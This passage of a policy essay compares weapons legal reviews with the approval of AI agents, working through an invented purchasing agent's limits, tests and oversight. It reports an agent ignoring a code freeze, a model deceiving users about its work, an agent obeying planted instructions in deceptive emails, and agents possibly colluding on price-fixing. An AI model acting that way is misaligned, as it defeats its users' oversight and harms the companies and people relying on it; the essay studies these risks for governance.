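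Some companies also let outsiders test models before release. This is more independent than self-review, but the developer usually decides whom to invite, how much access to give them and whether to act on what they find. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed making such checks compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

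David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the objection applies more to who writes the rules than to outside testing itself, and a law could require testing only from companies with the most capable models.

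### What the law requires of developers

The European Union and California both regulate the developers of powerful models, though neither requires an official to approve a model before release.

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that accompanies the law also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

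The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore refuse a model, but it normally does so after the model is on the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty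 can reach $1 million per violation, but the state cannot use the law to stop a release.

Both laws leave gaps because they rely on a threshold of computing power. A company that finds a more efficient way to train may build a dangerous model that falls below it.

They also barely address the decisions that most agents make. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An agent that deletes a customer's database does far less harm than that. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including its test for substantial modifications, will apply to some of these ordinary uses, but not before December 2027.

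### What the deploying company approves

For an ordinary agent, the most important approval comes from the company that deploys it. That company decides which accounts and tools the agent gets, and which of its decisions a person must check. If the company connects the agent to its payroll system, it knows that system but usually cannot inspect how the model works. The developer tested the model without knowing it would be connected to that system.

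A state that buys a missile is in much the same position as a company that buys an AI agent, but Article 36 does not let the state rely on the seller's review. No general law in the EU or California requires a company to do its own review of every agent it buys, although the company may have duties in particular fields, such as data protection or banking. The manager who approves the agent may also expect to save money by using it.

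AI agents raise the same problem that Sari describes for networks of weapons. A model from one supplier may work with an email tool from another and a payment service from a third. Even if each supplier has tested its own part thoroughly, only the deploying company can test the combination.

| | New weapon | AI model | AI agent in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The state that wants to use it | The developer that wants to sell it | The company that wants to use it |
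| Independence | Lawyers may sit outside the chain of command but work for the same government | Outside testers, mostly by invitation | Whatever the company arranges |
| Publicity | Some states publish methods, rarely results | Developers publish many test results | Usually none |
| Power to refuse | The reviewer's refusal should end the project, but outsiders have no veto | The developer can refuse, and the European Commission can order withdrawal | The company can refuse or limit access |
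| Liability | Mainly the state, and individuals for crimes | Developers face fines and lawsuits | The company answers to customers and others it harms |

Weapons reviews are stricter about refusal than AI developers are, since military usefulness cannot justify approving an unlawful weapon, though in practice the reviewer's own government has to enforce the refusal. The American senior review, by contrast, can be waived for urgent need. AI developers disclose more to the public than weapons reviewers do.

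The approval of AI can also be made more independent than weapons reviews. A government can send inspectors into a company, as Amodei proposes, and fine the company if it refuses. No authority has comparable power over states, so proposals for weapons reviews often rely on voluntary exchange.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

People harmed by an AI agent are also more likely to get a court to hear their case than civilians harmed by a foreign army, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule resembles the principle that responsibility for weapons cannot pass to machines, but in the California cases a court can award damages.

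The law does not make the company automatically liable, so the company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. A developer may blame the access the company gave the agent, while the company blames the model. Their contract may settle who pays in the end, and suppliers' standard terms usually cap what a business customer can recover from them.

The EU is making some of these claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new directive that treats software as a product. If a defective product injures someone or damages their property, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The directive also covers the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes, but it excludes purely financial losses. A family whose agent destroyed their photographs might therefore have a claim. A company that lost its customer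 database would have to rely on its contract or on other law, as would a family whose agent paid for the wrong hotel.

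## A weapons-style review of one AI agent

This example and its figures are invented. A European company with 300 employees makes commercial ovens and wants an AI agent to run its purchasing. The agent would read suppliers' emails, compare offers, place orders and pay invoices, often outside working hours. The finance director reviews the agent because the purchasing manager expects it to save work and may be too keen to approve it.

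### The system and its expected use

A weapons reviewer starts with a technical description and the intended use. This agent's powers resemble those of Dots, the assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls them "always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility". Each dot has its own computer, works across the apps its user connects, and pursues goals within limits the user sets. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps and that users can open a dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, but it has read-only access to the user's apps while it does so.

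OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents that have their own credentials and that an employer sets up for a single job. It has tested some on procurement and invoices. Its early purchasing software did much less. OpenAI's head of procure-to-pay told Procurement Magazine (2025) that the team's first agent summarised purchase requests, which had taken staff 20 to 40 minutes to assess. By May 2026, OpenAI was building a procurement agent in its own finance department with the accounting firm PwC (OpenAI, 2026).

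Dots do not yet spend money alone through OpenAI's payment service, which is available only in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that agents never get the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user sees the items and the total before approving the purchase, for example with a fingerprint. Such a purchase is not a delegated decision, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The invented agent already makes small purchases without asking.

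Other actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information must pass a check called auto-review. If software does the checking, the decision to take an action that passes is still a delegated one.

The company expects the agent to place about 300 orders a month for parts, tools and office supplies, nearly all from 80 suppliers it already uses. The finance director also asks how the staff will use the agent in practice, as a weapons reviewer would look at the doctrine for using a weapon. The purchasing team plans to leave it running overnight because suppliers in Asia answer emails then.

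### The rules it must not break

As in a weapons review, outright prohibitions come first. For this agent, the main one is sanctions law.

- Sanctions law: the company may not pay people or firms on the sanctions lists, or generally firms that they own. An agent that compares only names will miss a supplier whose owner is on a list.
- Spending authority: the purchasing manager can commit the company to €10,000, and a director must sign for anything larger. The agent cannot have more authority than the manager, and it must not split a large order into small ones to stay under a limit.
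- Contract law: an order that the agent sends will usually bind the company, even if no employee has read it. Accepting a supplier's terms can also bind it, perhaps to a subscription that renews itself every year.
- Data protection law: suppliers' emails contain names, phone numbers and sometimes the private bank details of people who work for themselves. The company may use these for purchasing but not for unrelated purposes.

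Spending authority is company policy, so it would have no counterpart in an Article 36 review. In this respect, the review of the agent is closer to the American senior review.

### What the agent may do alone

The finance director sorts the agent's actions by type, possible harm and reversibility.

| Action | Main consideration | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read emails and compare offers | Strangers can plant instructions in an email | Alone |
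| Order standard goods or services from a known supplier | The company can usually return or cancel them | Alone, up to a spending limit |
| Order custom-made parts, or anything from a new supplier | A mistake is hard to undo | A person approves |
| Pay an invoice | The bank can rarely get the money back | Alone, up to the limit, if the invoice matches an order and a delivery |
| Update a supplier's contact details | Anyone can correct a mistake | Alone |
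| Change a supplier's bank details | This redirects every later payment | Never |

A warehouse employee confirms each delivery, so the agent cannot produce all the evidence for a payment alone. The company should also use the "Custom Rules" that OpenAI lets users write for their dots. But an agent can ignore a written rule, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, so the company also gives its agent a login that cannot edit bank details.

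### How long an instruction lasts

The purchasing manager asks for 50 pairs of gloves at nine in the morning, and at two a colleague finds a full box in a cupboard, so the request may be out of date. Suppose records show that an open request goes out of date about once in 200 working hours, which makes r 0.005 per hour in the model of outdated launch decisions. At an accepted risk of 5%, an instruction would stay valid for about ten working hours. The finance director rounds this down to eight, or one working day, which lowers the risk to 4%. Nights do not count, because the company's plans rarely change then.

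A 4% risk is tolerable for gloves because the company can return them. Most orders go out within an hour, when the risk is only about 0.5%. Payments are harder to reverse, so the agent has to check the delivery record, the bank account and the sanctions lists again shortly before it pays.

Dots can also take on open-ended work, such as keeping a stockroom full. If the needs behind such work change about once in 500 working days, an instruction can stand for about 25 working days under the same 5% limit, so the manager has to renew standing instructions every month.

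Logins also need an end date. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that after one approval, a dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The agent could keep access to a supplier's shop long after the order that required it, so the company clears the cookies every evening.

### The test evidence

The finance director sets the tolerated error rate before seeing any results. The company's staff make a serious purchasing mistake about once in 500 orders, and the agent should do at least twice as well, so the standard is 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n bound, the agent must complete 3,000 varied test purchases without a serious mistake to support the claim that it meets this standard.

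Serious mistakes include ordering something nobody requested, paying the wrong amount or account, dealing with a sanctioned firm, and reporting work that the agent has not done. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model behind Dots, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Testers should therefore compare the agent's reports with the bank's and suppliers' records.

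Suppose the agent passes 3,000 runs with simulated suppliers. The company then gives it real requests for a month but holds back every order and payment. One of the 300 orders is badly wrong. The agent asks for 50 boxes of gloves instead of 50 pairs. This supplier prices gloves by the box, whereas every simulated supplier priced goods by the item.

One mistake in 300 orders is consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce at least one mistake in that many orders about a quarter of the time. But the mistake involved a kind of supplier that was missing from the tests, so the testers add such suppliers and correct the agent's instructions. Because the correction changes the system, they run all 3,000 tests again, and this time the agent passes with box prices included.

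The testers also send 200 deceptive emails. The agent obeys four of them, and each time the accounting software blocks the payment. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI says its own protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. The finance director therefore assumes that an attack will eventually work and limits how much money the company can lose to it.

### The spending limit

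For ordinary mistakes, the limit follows from the error rate. If every mistaken order is a total loss, the expected loss per month is at most

300 orders × 1/1,000 × the limit per order

The company is willing to lose €300 a month this way, so it limits each order to €1,000. The same limit applies to each invoice the agent pays on its own.

An attacker would make more than one payment, so the agent also needs a daily cap. On a normal working day, the agent places about 15 orders averaging €300, for a total of €4,500. A cap of €6,000 leaves some room for busy days. The company applies the cap separately to orders and payments, so an attack noticed within a day could cost €6,000 in payments, plus unwanted orders that the company may be able to cancel. If nobody compares the bank statement with the orders each morning, the loss can repeat every day.

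### Who can stop it

Riley reports that OpenAI's monitoring can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. But OpenAI has no reason to notice that an oven maker is buying too many gloves, so the oven maker names three people who can stop the agent: the purchasing manager, the manager's deputy and the finance director. Each can disable the agent's logins at the bank and in the accounting software, which works even if the agent keeps running.

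The agent may prepare payments at any hour, but the bank sends them in one batch at four in the afternoon. This gives people time to cancel a payment, and the delay does little harm because most suppliers allow weeks to pay. If all three people are away, the batch waits. Whoever stops the agent also takes over its open orders, so that the factory still gets the deliveries it needs.

### What would reopen the review

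A new underlying model means repeating the tests, and a new account, kind of task or relevant law means a new review.

The ICRC also wants a weapon reviewed again when new evidence emerges about its performance, even if nobody has altered it. For the agent, three serious mistakes in three months could trigger a new review. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would make that many in only about 6% of three-month periods, so the approval would probably have been based on a wrong figure.

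Growth in the number of orders can also undermine the approval. If the company starts placing 600 orders a month, the expected loss doubles even though the agent is no worse, and the limit per order should fall to €500. Someone will notice this only if the original calculation is on file. For weapons, the ICRC recommends keeping an archive of past opinions, partly because it helps when a modified version comes up for review.

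### The decision

The finance director approves the agent with conditions. The evidence does not justify letting the agent spend without limits, but rejecting it would give up the savings on hundreds of small orders where a mistake costs little.

| Condition | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| No more than €1,000 per order or payment, counting a week's orders from one supplier together | The accounting software |
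| No more than €6,000 a day | The accounting software for orders, the bank for payments |
| Requests lapse after eight working hours, and standing instructions after a month | The purchasing software |
| Payments go only to accounts on file | The bank's list of approved payees |
| Staff phone the supplier, on the number on file, before changing its bank details | The staff |
| The agent works only on purchasing | Its logins, and otherwise the staff |

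The last two conditions are the weakest because they rely on people who are busy and may not have read the approval.

### A supplier changes its bank details

In March, an email that seems to come from a hinge supplier gives a new bank account for its next invoice. The invoice is for €900 and matches a real order and delivery, so it passes the spending limit and the matching rule. The payment is stopped because the new account is not on the list of approved payees. The agent cannot add it, so it sends the request to an employee, who phones the supplier and learns that the supplier has not changed banks.

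A patient fraudster could still succeed. Suppose an earlier email had announced a new phone number, and the agent had updated the supplier's contact details, as the approval allows. The employee would then phone the fraudster, who would confirm the new account. The finance director had judged each action separately and missed the danger of combining them. Changing a phone number had seemed harmless because anyone can correct a wrong one, but the company also relies on the number to verify bank details.

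The spending limits would reduce the loss only for invoices the agent pays alone. If a director approved a €40,000 invoice from the same supplier, that money would go to the fraudster too. The remedy is to let only staff change phone numbers, and to have them confirm a new number by calling the old one.

### The company starts using the agent for hiring

In June, the personnel manager wants the agent to screen applicants for a warehouse job. Connecting it to the personnel files would require a new login, which triggers a new review. That review would have to start almost from the beginning, with discrimination law and the AI Act's rules on screening software. The 3,000 test purchases are not evidence of how the agent would judge a CV. The loss calculation does not carry over either, because the company cannot reverse an unfair rejection the way it can return a purchase.

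However, the personnel manager could email 40 CVs to the agent and ask for a ranking. The agent would need no new login, and it is already allowed to read emails and compare offers on its own. The ranking involves no payment or order, so the accounting software would not block it. The written rule is the only safeguard, and the company might not discover the breach until someone checks a sample of the agent's work.

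The agent could end up choosing people even if no one tries to use it for hiring. If a production manager asks for a week of technical drawing at €900, and the company has used several freelancers before, each counts as a known supplier, and the agent may pick one as it would pick a glove supplier. To prevent this, the finance director would have to require a person's approval for any order that pays for a particular individual's work.

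## Where the comparison fails

The oven maker could borrow so much from weapons reviews because its agent had a narrow job. The general case for borrowing is more ambitious and has three premises:

1. Weapons reviews give real assurance about decisions that nobody will check.
2. AI agents pose the same problem as autonomous weapons.
3. Whatever makes weapons reviews work already exists for agents, or someone could build it.

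If all three are true, companies should review their agents roughly as states are supposed to review their weapons. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but several authors have made parts of it.

### Authors who link weapons and agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, so the term covers autonomous weapons as well as office software. The paper proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register every agent to a person or organisation that is responsible for it and turn the agent's orders into rules that software checks before each action.

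In a fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains where it will probably lose contact. A planner adds rules to the ordinary mission order, an officer approves them, and a chip in the drone blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them. For military systems in general, such rules would set the area, time period and classes of target, and the machine's authority to act would end at those limits even if nobody could contact it.

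Under the proposal by Blycha and colleagues, armed forces would still review each weapon, and they would tie the review to the registered version of its software so that they noticed unauthorised changes. The proposal is still unproven in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies weapons review to software. Its hypothetical system defends computer networks and has a public "Article 36-style review", a log of its actions that legislators can examine, and a switch that stops it immediately. By the paper's scoring, the system has enough human control to act against most mixed targets, but not against purely civilian ones. Three independent raters then scored the same system and all put it below the threshold, which suggests that copying the form of a weapons review does not ensure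 agreement on the result.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons with the US transport department's policy on driverless vehicles. It distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the machine's performance. The Pentagon insisted on human judgement, while the transport department had stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver.

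Some authors instead use civilian practice as a model for the military. Minor looked to civilian regulation for ways to improve weapons reviews, and UNODA's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) has a chapter of lessons from the civilian AI industry. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a permit for each high-risk use of AI and takes aviation, medicines and finance as its models.

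### Whether weapons reviews work

States publish almost no results from their weapons reviews, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews give real assurance. A researcher would need to know how many unlawful weapons the reviewers stopped, how many they let through, and how approved weapons performed in war. Even if states published the number of refusals, a low number could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that designers obey the law because they expect a review.

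A favourable review also gives other countries little to rely on. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog cites the official who reported on the drafting of Article 36 as saying that a state's finding that a weapon is lawful is not internationally binding.

Much of the harm may also come from how people use a system, and a review can influence that use only indirectly. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* attributes the civilian toll of Israel's targeting software in Gaza to a broader failure to follow humanitarian law rather than a straightforward breach of the duty to review.

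Supporters of applying this model to AI agents can reply that a review is worthwhile even though it cannot guarantee lawful use, because it makes someone outside the project ask for evidence and set conditions before anyone activates the system. Conroy doubts that a focus on predictability will prevent much harm, but still ranks stronger weapons reviews as the easiest way to make autonomous weapons comply better with the law.

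A company can adopt the method without the secrecy. It could count its agents' mistakes before and after introducing reviews, and might know within a year whether the reviews helped. This is a good reason to try the method, but nobody can yet cite a record of success in weapons reviews as evidence that it works.

### One job or any job

The Phalanx shoots down whatever approaches a ship in a threatening way. Conroy cites it as a system that engineers have made highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. Its reviewer can ask what else might approach a ship at a threatening speed, but no similar question covers an agent that can book a hotel one day and rewrite a contract the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence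 of actions in advance.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) attributes the difference to four features of agents built on language models: initiative, interpretation, the pursuit of goals, and a memory that changes as they work. In older military systems, engineers had to program goals beforehand, such as raising an alarm when something crossed a perimeter. A commander could tell a newer agent, in plain words, to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would then choose the sensors, weigh conflicting reports and decide when it had enough information.

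Before a Harpy takes off, the people launching it have decided what counts as a hostile radar. A flexible agent makes part of the equivalent decision itself, so its users approve an instruction without knowing how the agent will interpret it.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use flexible AI agents to combine intelligence or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. If that is correct, the law of war provides a reason to refuse such an agent but no tested way to approve one.

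However, a narrow deployment has a stated use even if its model does not. The oven maker's agent had a stated use, and the accounting software enforced its spending limit regardless of how the agent interpreted a request. Davidovic's conclusion also depends on lives being at stake, whereas a company can return a mistaken purchase such as the wrong gloves.

But the model keeps all its other abilities, so the personnel manager could email it 40 CVs. The reply is weakest for a personal assistant with access to all of someone's accounts and files and no fixed task, because there is no stated use to review.

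### Untrained users

The American directive requires training and doctrine for the people who operate autonomous weapons, but anyone with a subscription can start an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who have to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the results and foresee side effects all at once.

Experience may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

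Soldiers lose skills in the same way, and training only partly makes up for the loss. An employer can train its staff and decide who may start an agent with access to money. A family has no one to train its members, so it depends on the limits the supplier builds into the product.

### Many copies of the same agent

Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about one company a day is affected, and the chance that ten or more are affected on the same day is below one in a million. If a single hidden flaw causes all the mistakes, every company is affected on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. Each company faces the same error rate in both cases, so none of them could tell which case it was in by reviewing only its own agent.

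*The Agentic ETF* (2026) warns that financial agents relying on similar models and signals may crowd into the same trades and make prices swing more. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different companies will cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing, even though no company told its agent to.

Copies of a weapon can share a flaw, just as copies of an AI agent can. Every Harpy drone with the same faulty signal library would make the same mistake. But a state knows which weapons it owns and can ground them all, whereas a company that discovers a flaw in its agent cannot switch off the copies that other companies run.

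If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can often correct every copy at once. It can also limit the damage from a new version by releasing it to a few customers first. These measures help with a flaw in one supplier's model, but not with problems that arise when agents from several suppliers react to one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, leaves open how a regulator could examine many agents at once without relying on any one agent's account.

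### What records and simulations can make up for

AI agents are easier to test, pause and correct than weapons are. A company can also record what an agent reads and does, which should make it easier to learn from mistakes.

Ren and colleagues propose testing such records by asking whether a reviewer could use them alone to reconstruct one decision, including the agent's inputs, its tool use and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they surveyed recorded everything this requires.

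In one invented example, an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. The order records show what the agent bought, but not that the same false belief led to both purchases. To find that out, reviewers would need a record of when the agent stored and used the belief.

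Finding the cause is harder still when several agents work together. In a benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Simulation has limits even if the agent does not recognise that it is in one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most companies cannot afford to reliably test everything an agent might do over many steps. Recording and simulation are most useful for a narrow job, where a company can predict what it will need to record and which situations to simulate.

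### Whether there is a law to test against

A weapons reviewer can check a weapon against an established body of law, but reviewers of AI agents often have no comparable standard. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that one of the chief problems for an agency that licenses AI models is defining terms and setting precise criteria.

Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap". Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to.

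But civilian law already sets many limits. The oven maker had to comply with sanctions, contract and data protection law whether a person or an agent did the buying. Courts can also apply existing law to new machines. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The law of war is also less settled than this objection implies. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. No treaty sets a maximum failure rate for targeting software, just as contract law sets no limit on how often an AI agent may order the wrong product.

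Humanitarian law contains rules for planning an attack, so a reviewer can ask in advance whether a weapon would let people follow them. A company approving an AI agent's decisions has to gather its rules from many fields of law, and some of those fields mainly settle who pays after something has gone wrong, so it has to write part of the standard itself.

### Who judges each launch

A weapons review leaves the judgement about each launch to a commander, whom Just Security describes as a crucial link between design and deployment.

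Users of AI agents often make no comparable judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses these requests.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

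The difference is too large to dismiss, although the testers were not working on their own projects and so may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the automated check the default for many customers.

Software can take over the user's judgement for commands that would be dangerous in almost any circumstances, but not where the decision depends on facts that only the user knows.

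Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected many as ineffective rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. Approving a plan is much closer to a commander's decision than approving a single command is. Users may therefore judge more carefully if an agent asks them to approve one plan with clear limits than if it asks about every step.

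### Harm that the law of war accepts

Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may accept some civilian deaths for military advantage. Under a similar rule for companies, a debt collector's AI agent could knowingly freeze the accounts of some people who owed nothing if it recovered enough money from those who did. Few people would accept this, because the people who owed nothing never agreed to the risk and the benefit goes to someone else.

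The oven maker also accepted some losses, but it was risking its own money.

Civilian life does tolerate some harm to strangers. Governments allow lorries on the roads although they kill people every year, and courts that decide whether someone was careless may weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it could have prevented. But a haulage company whose driver carelessly injures someone normally has to pay compensation, while a civilian injured in a lawful attack may have no right to any. The company also cannot ignore the speed limit because a delivery is especially profitable.

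A company reviewing an agent should therefore leave out the step of weighing other people's losses against its own gain. It can ask whether it has taken reasonable care, and whether anyone the agent harms can get the mistake corrected or be compensated. The rest of the weapons review does not depend on that step. For example, a reviewer does not need to decide how much harm a system's benefits would justify before asking whether anyone can direct and limit it.

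### Aircraft certification and trading rules

Two civilian approval systems might fit agents better. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and financial regulators place controls on automated trading programs.

In aircraft certification, engineers grade each function by what would happen if it failed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the grade determines how likely a failure is allowed to be. A reviewer could grade an AI agent's tasks the same way, requiring little evidence to approve comparing prices and much more to approve paying invoices.

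*Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the aviation standard DO-178. That record depends on whether software that correctly follows a dangerous specification counts as having failed. In 2018 and 2019, such software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft because of faulty sensor readings, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

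Aviation's certification method also works badly for AI. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that certifiers of the most critical software expect to trace every requirement to the code and all code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a neural network. Certifiers also object to code that serves no requirement, even if it works correctly. By that standard, nearly everything a general-purpose model can do would be a defect in an agent whose job is to buy gloves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient to certify machine learning at every level of criticality.

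Zietsman would apply aviation's standards to an agent's written instructions instead, because these stay the same until someone edits them. They would have to specify how to check the agent's work and when the instructions stop being valid. This would improve many instructions, but it would not show that the agent follows them.

Trading rules focus more on limiting what a program can do. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes the US Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed pre-set limits on credit, price or size before they reach the market. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so a customer's program cannot loosen them.

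The rule protects the market only if the checks work. The rule was already in force in August 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The regulator later fined the company for inadequate controls.

European rules also require tests before deployment, live monitoring and records. But according to Ren and colleagues, AI agents break three assumptions behind the existing regimes: that someone has written down the logic behind each decision, that the firm's own books show the state of the system, and that an approved version always does the same thing with the same inputs. In April 2026, American bank regulators issued new guidance on the risks of financial models that excluded AI agents.

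A limit on order size does not depend on any of these assumptions. It works the same way whether the order comes from a simple formula, an agent with a false belief in its memory, or an attacker. Trading rules are therefore a better model than aircraft certification for agents that spend money or send messages, although aviation's grades would help a company decide how much evidence each task needs. Trading rules fit worst where software cannot measure the size of the harm. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants could treat hundreds of people unfairly without exceeding any limit.
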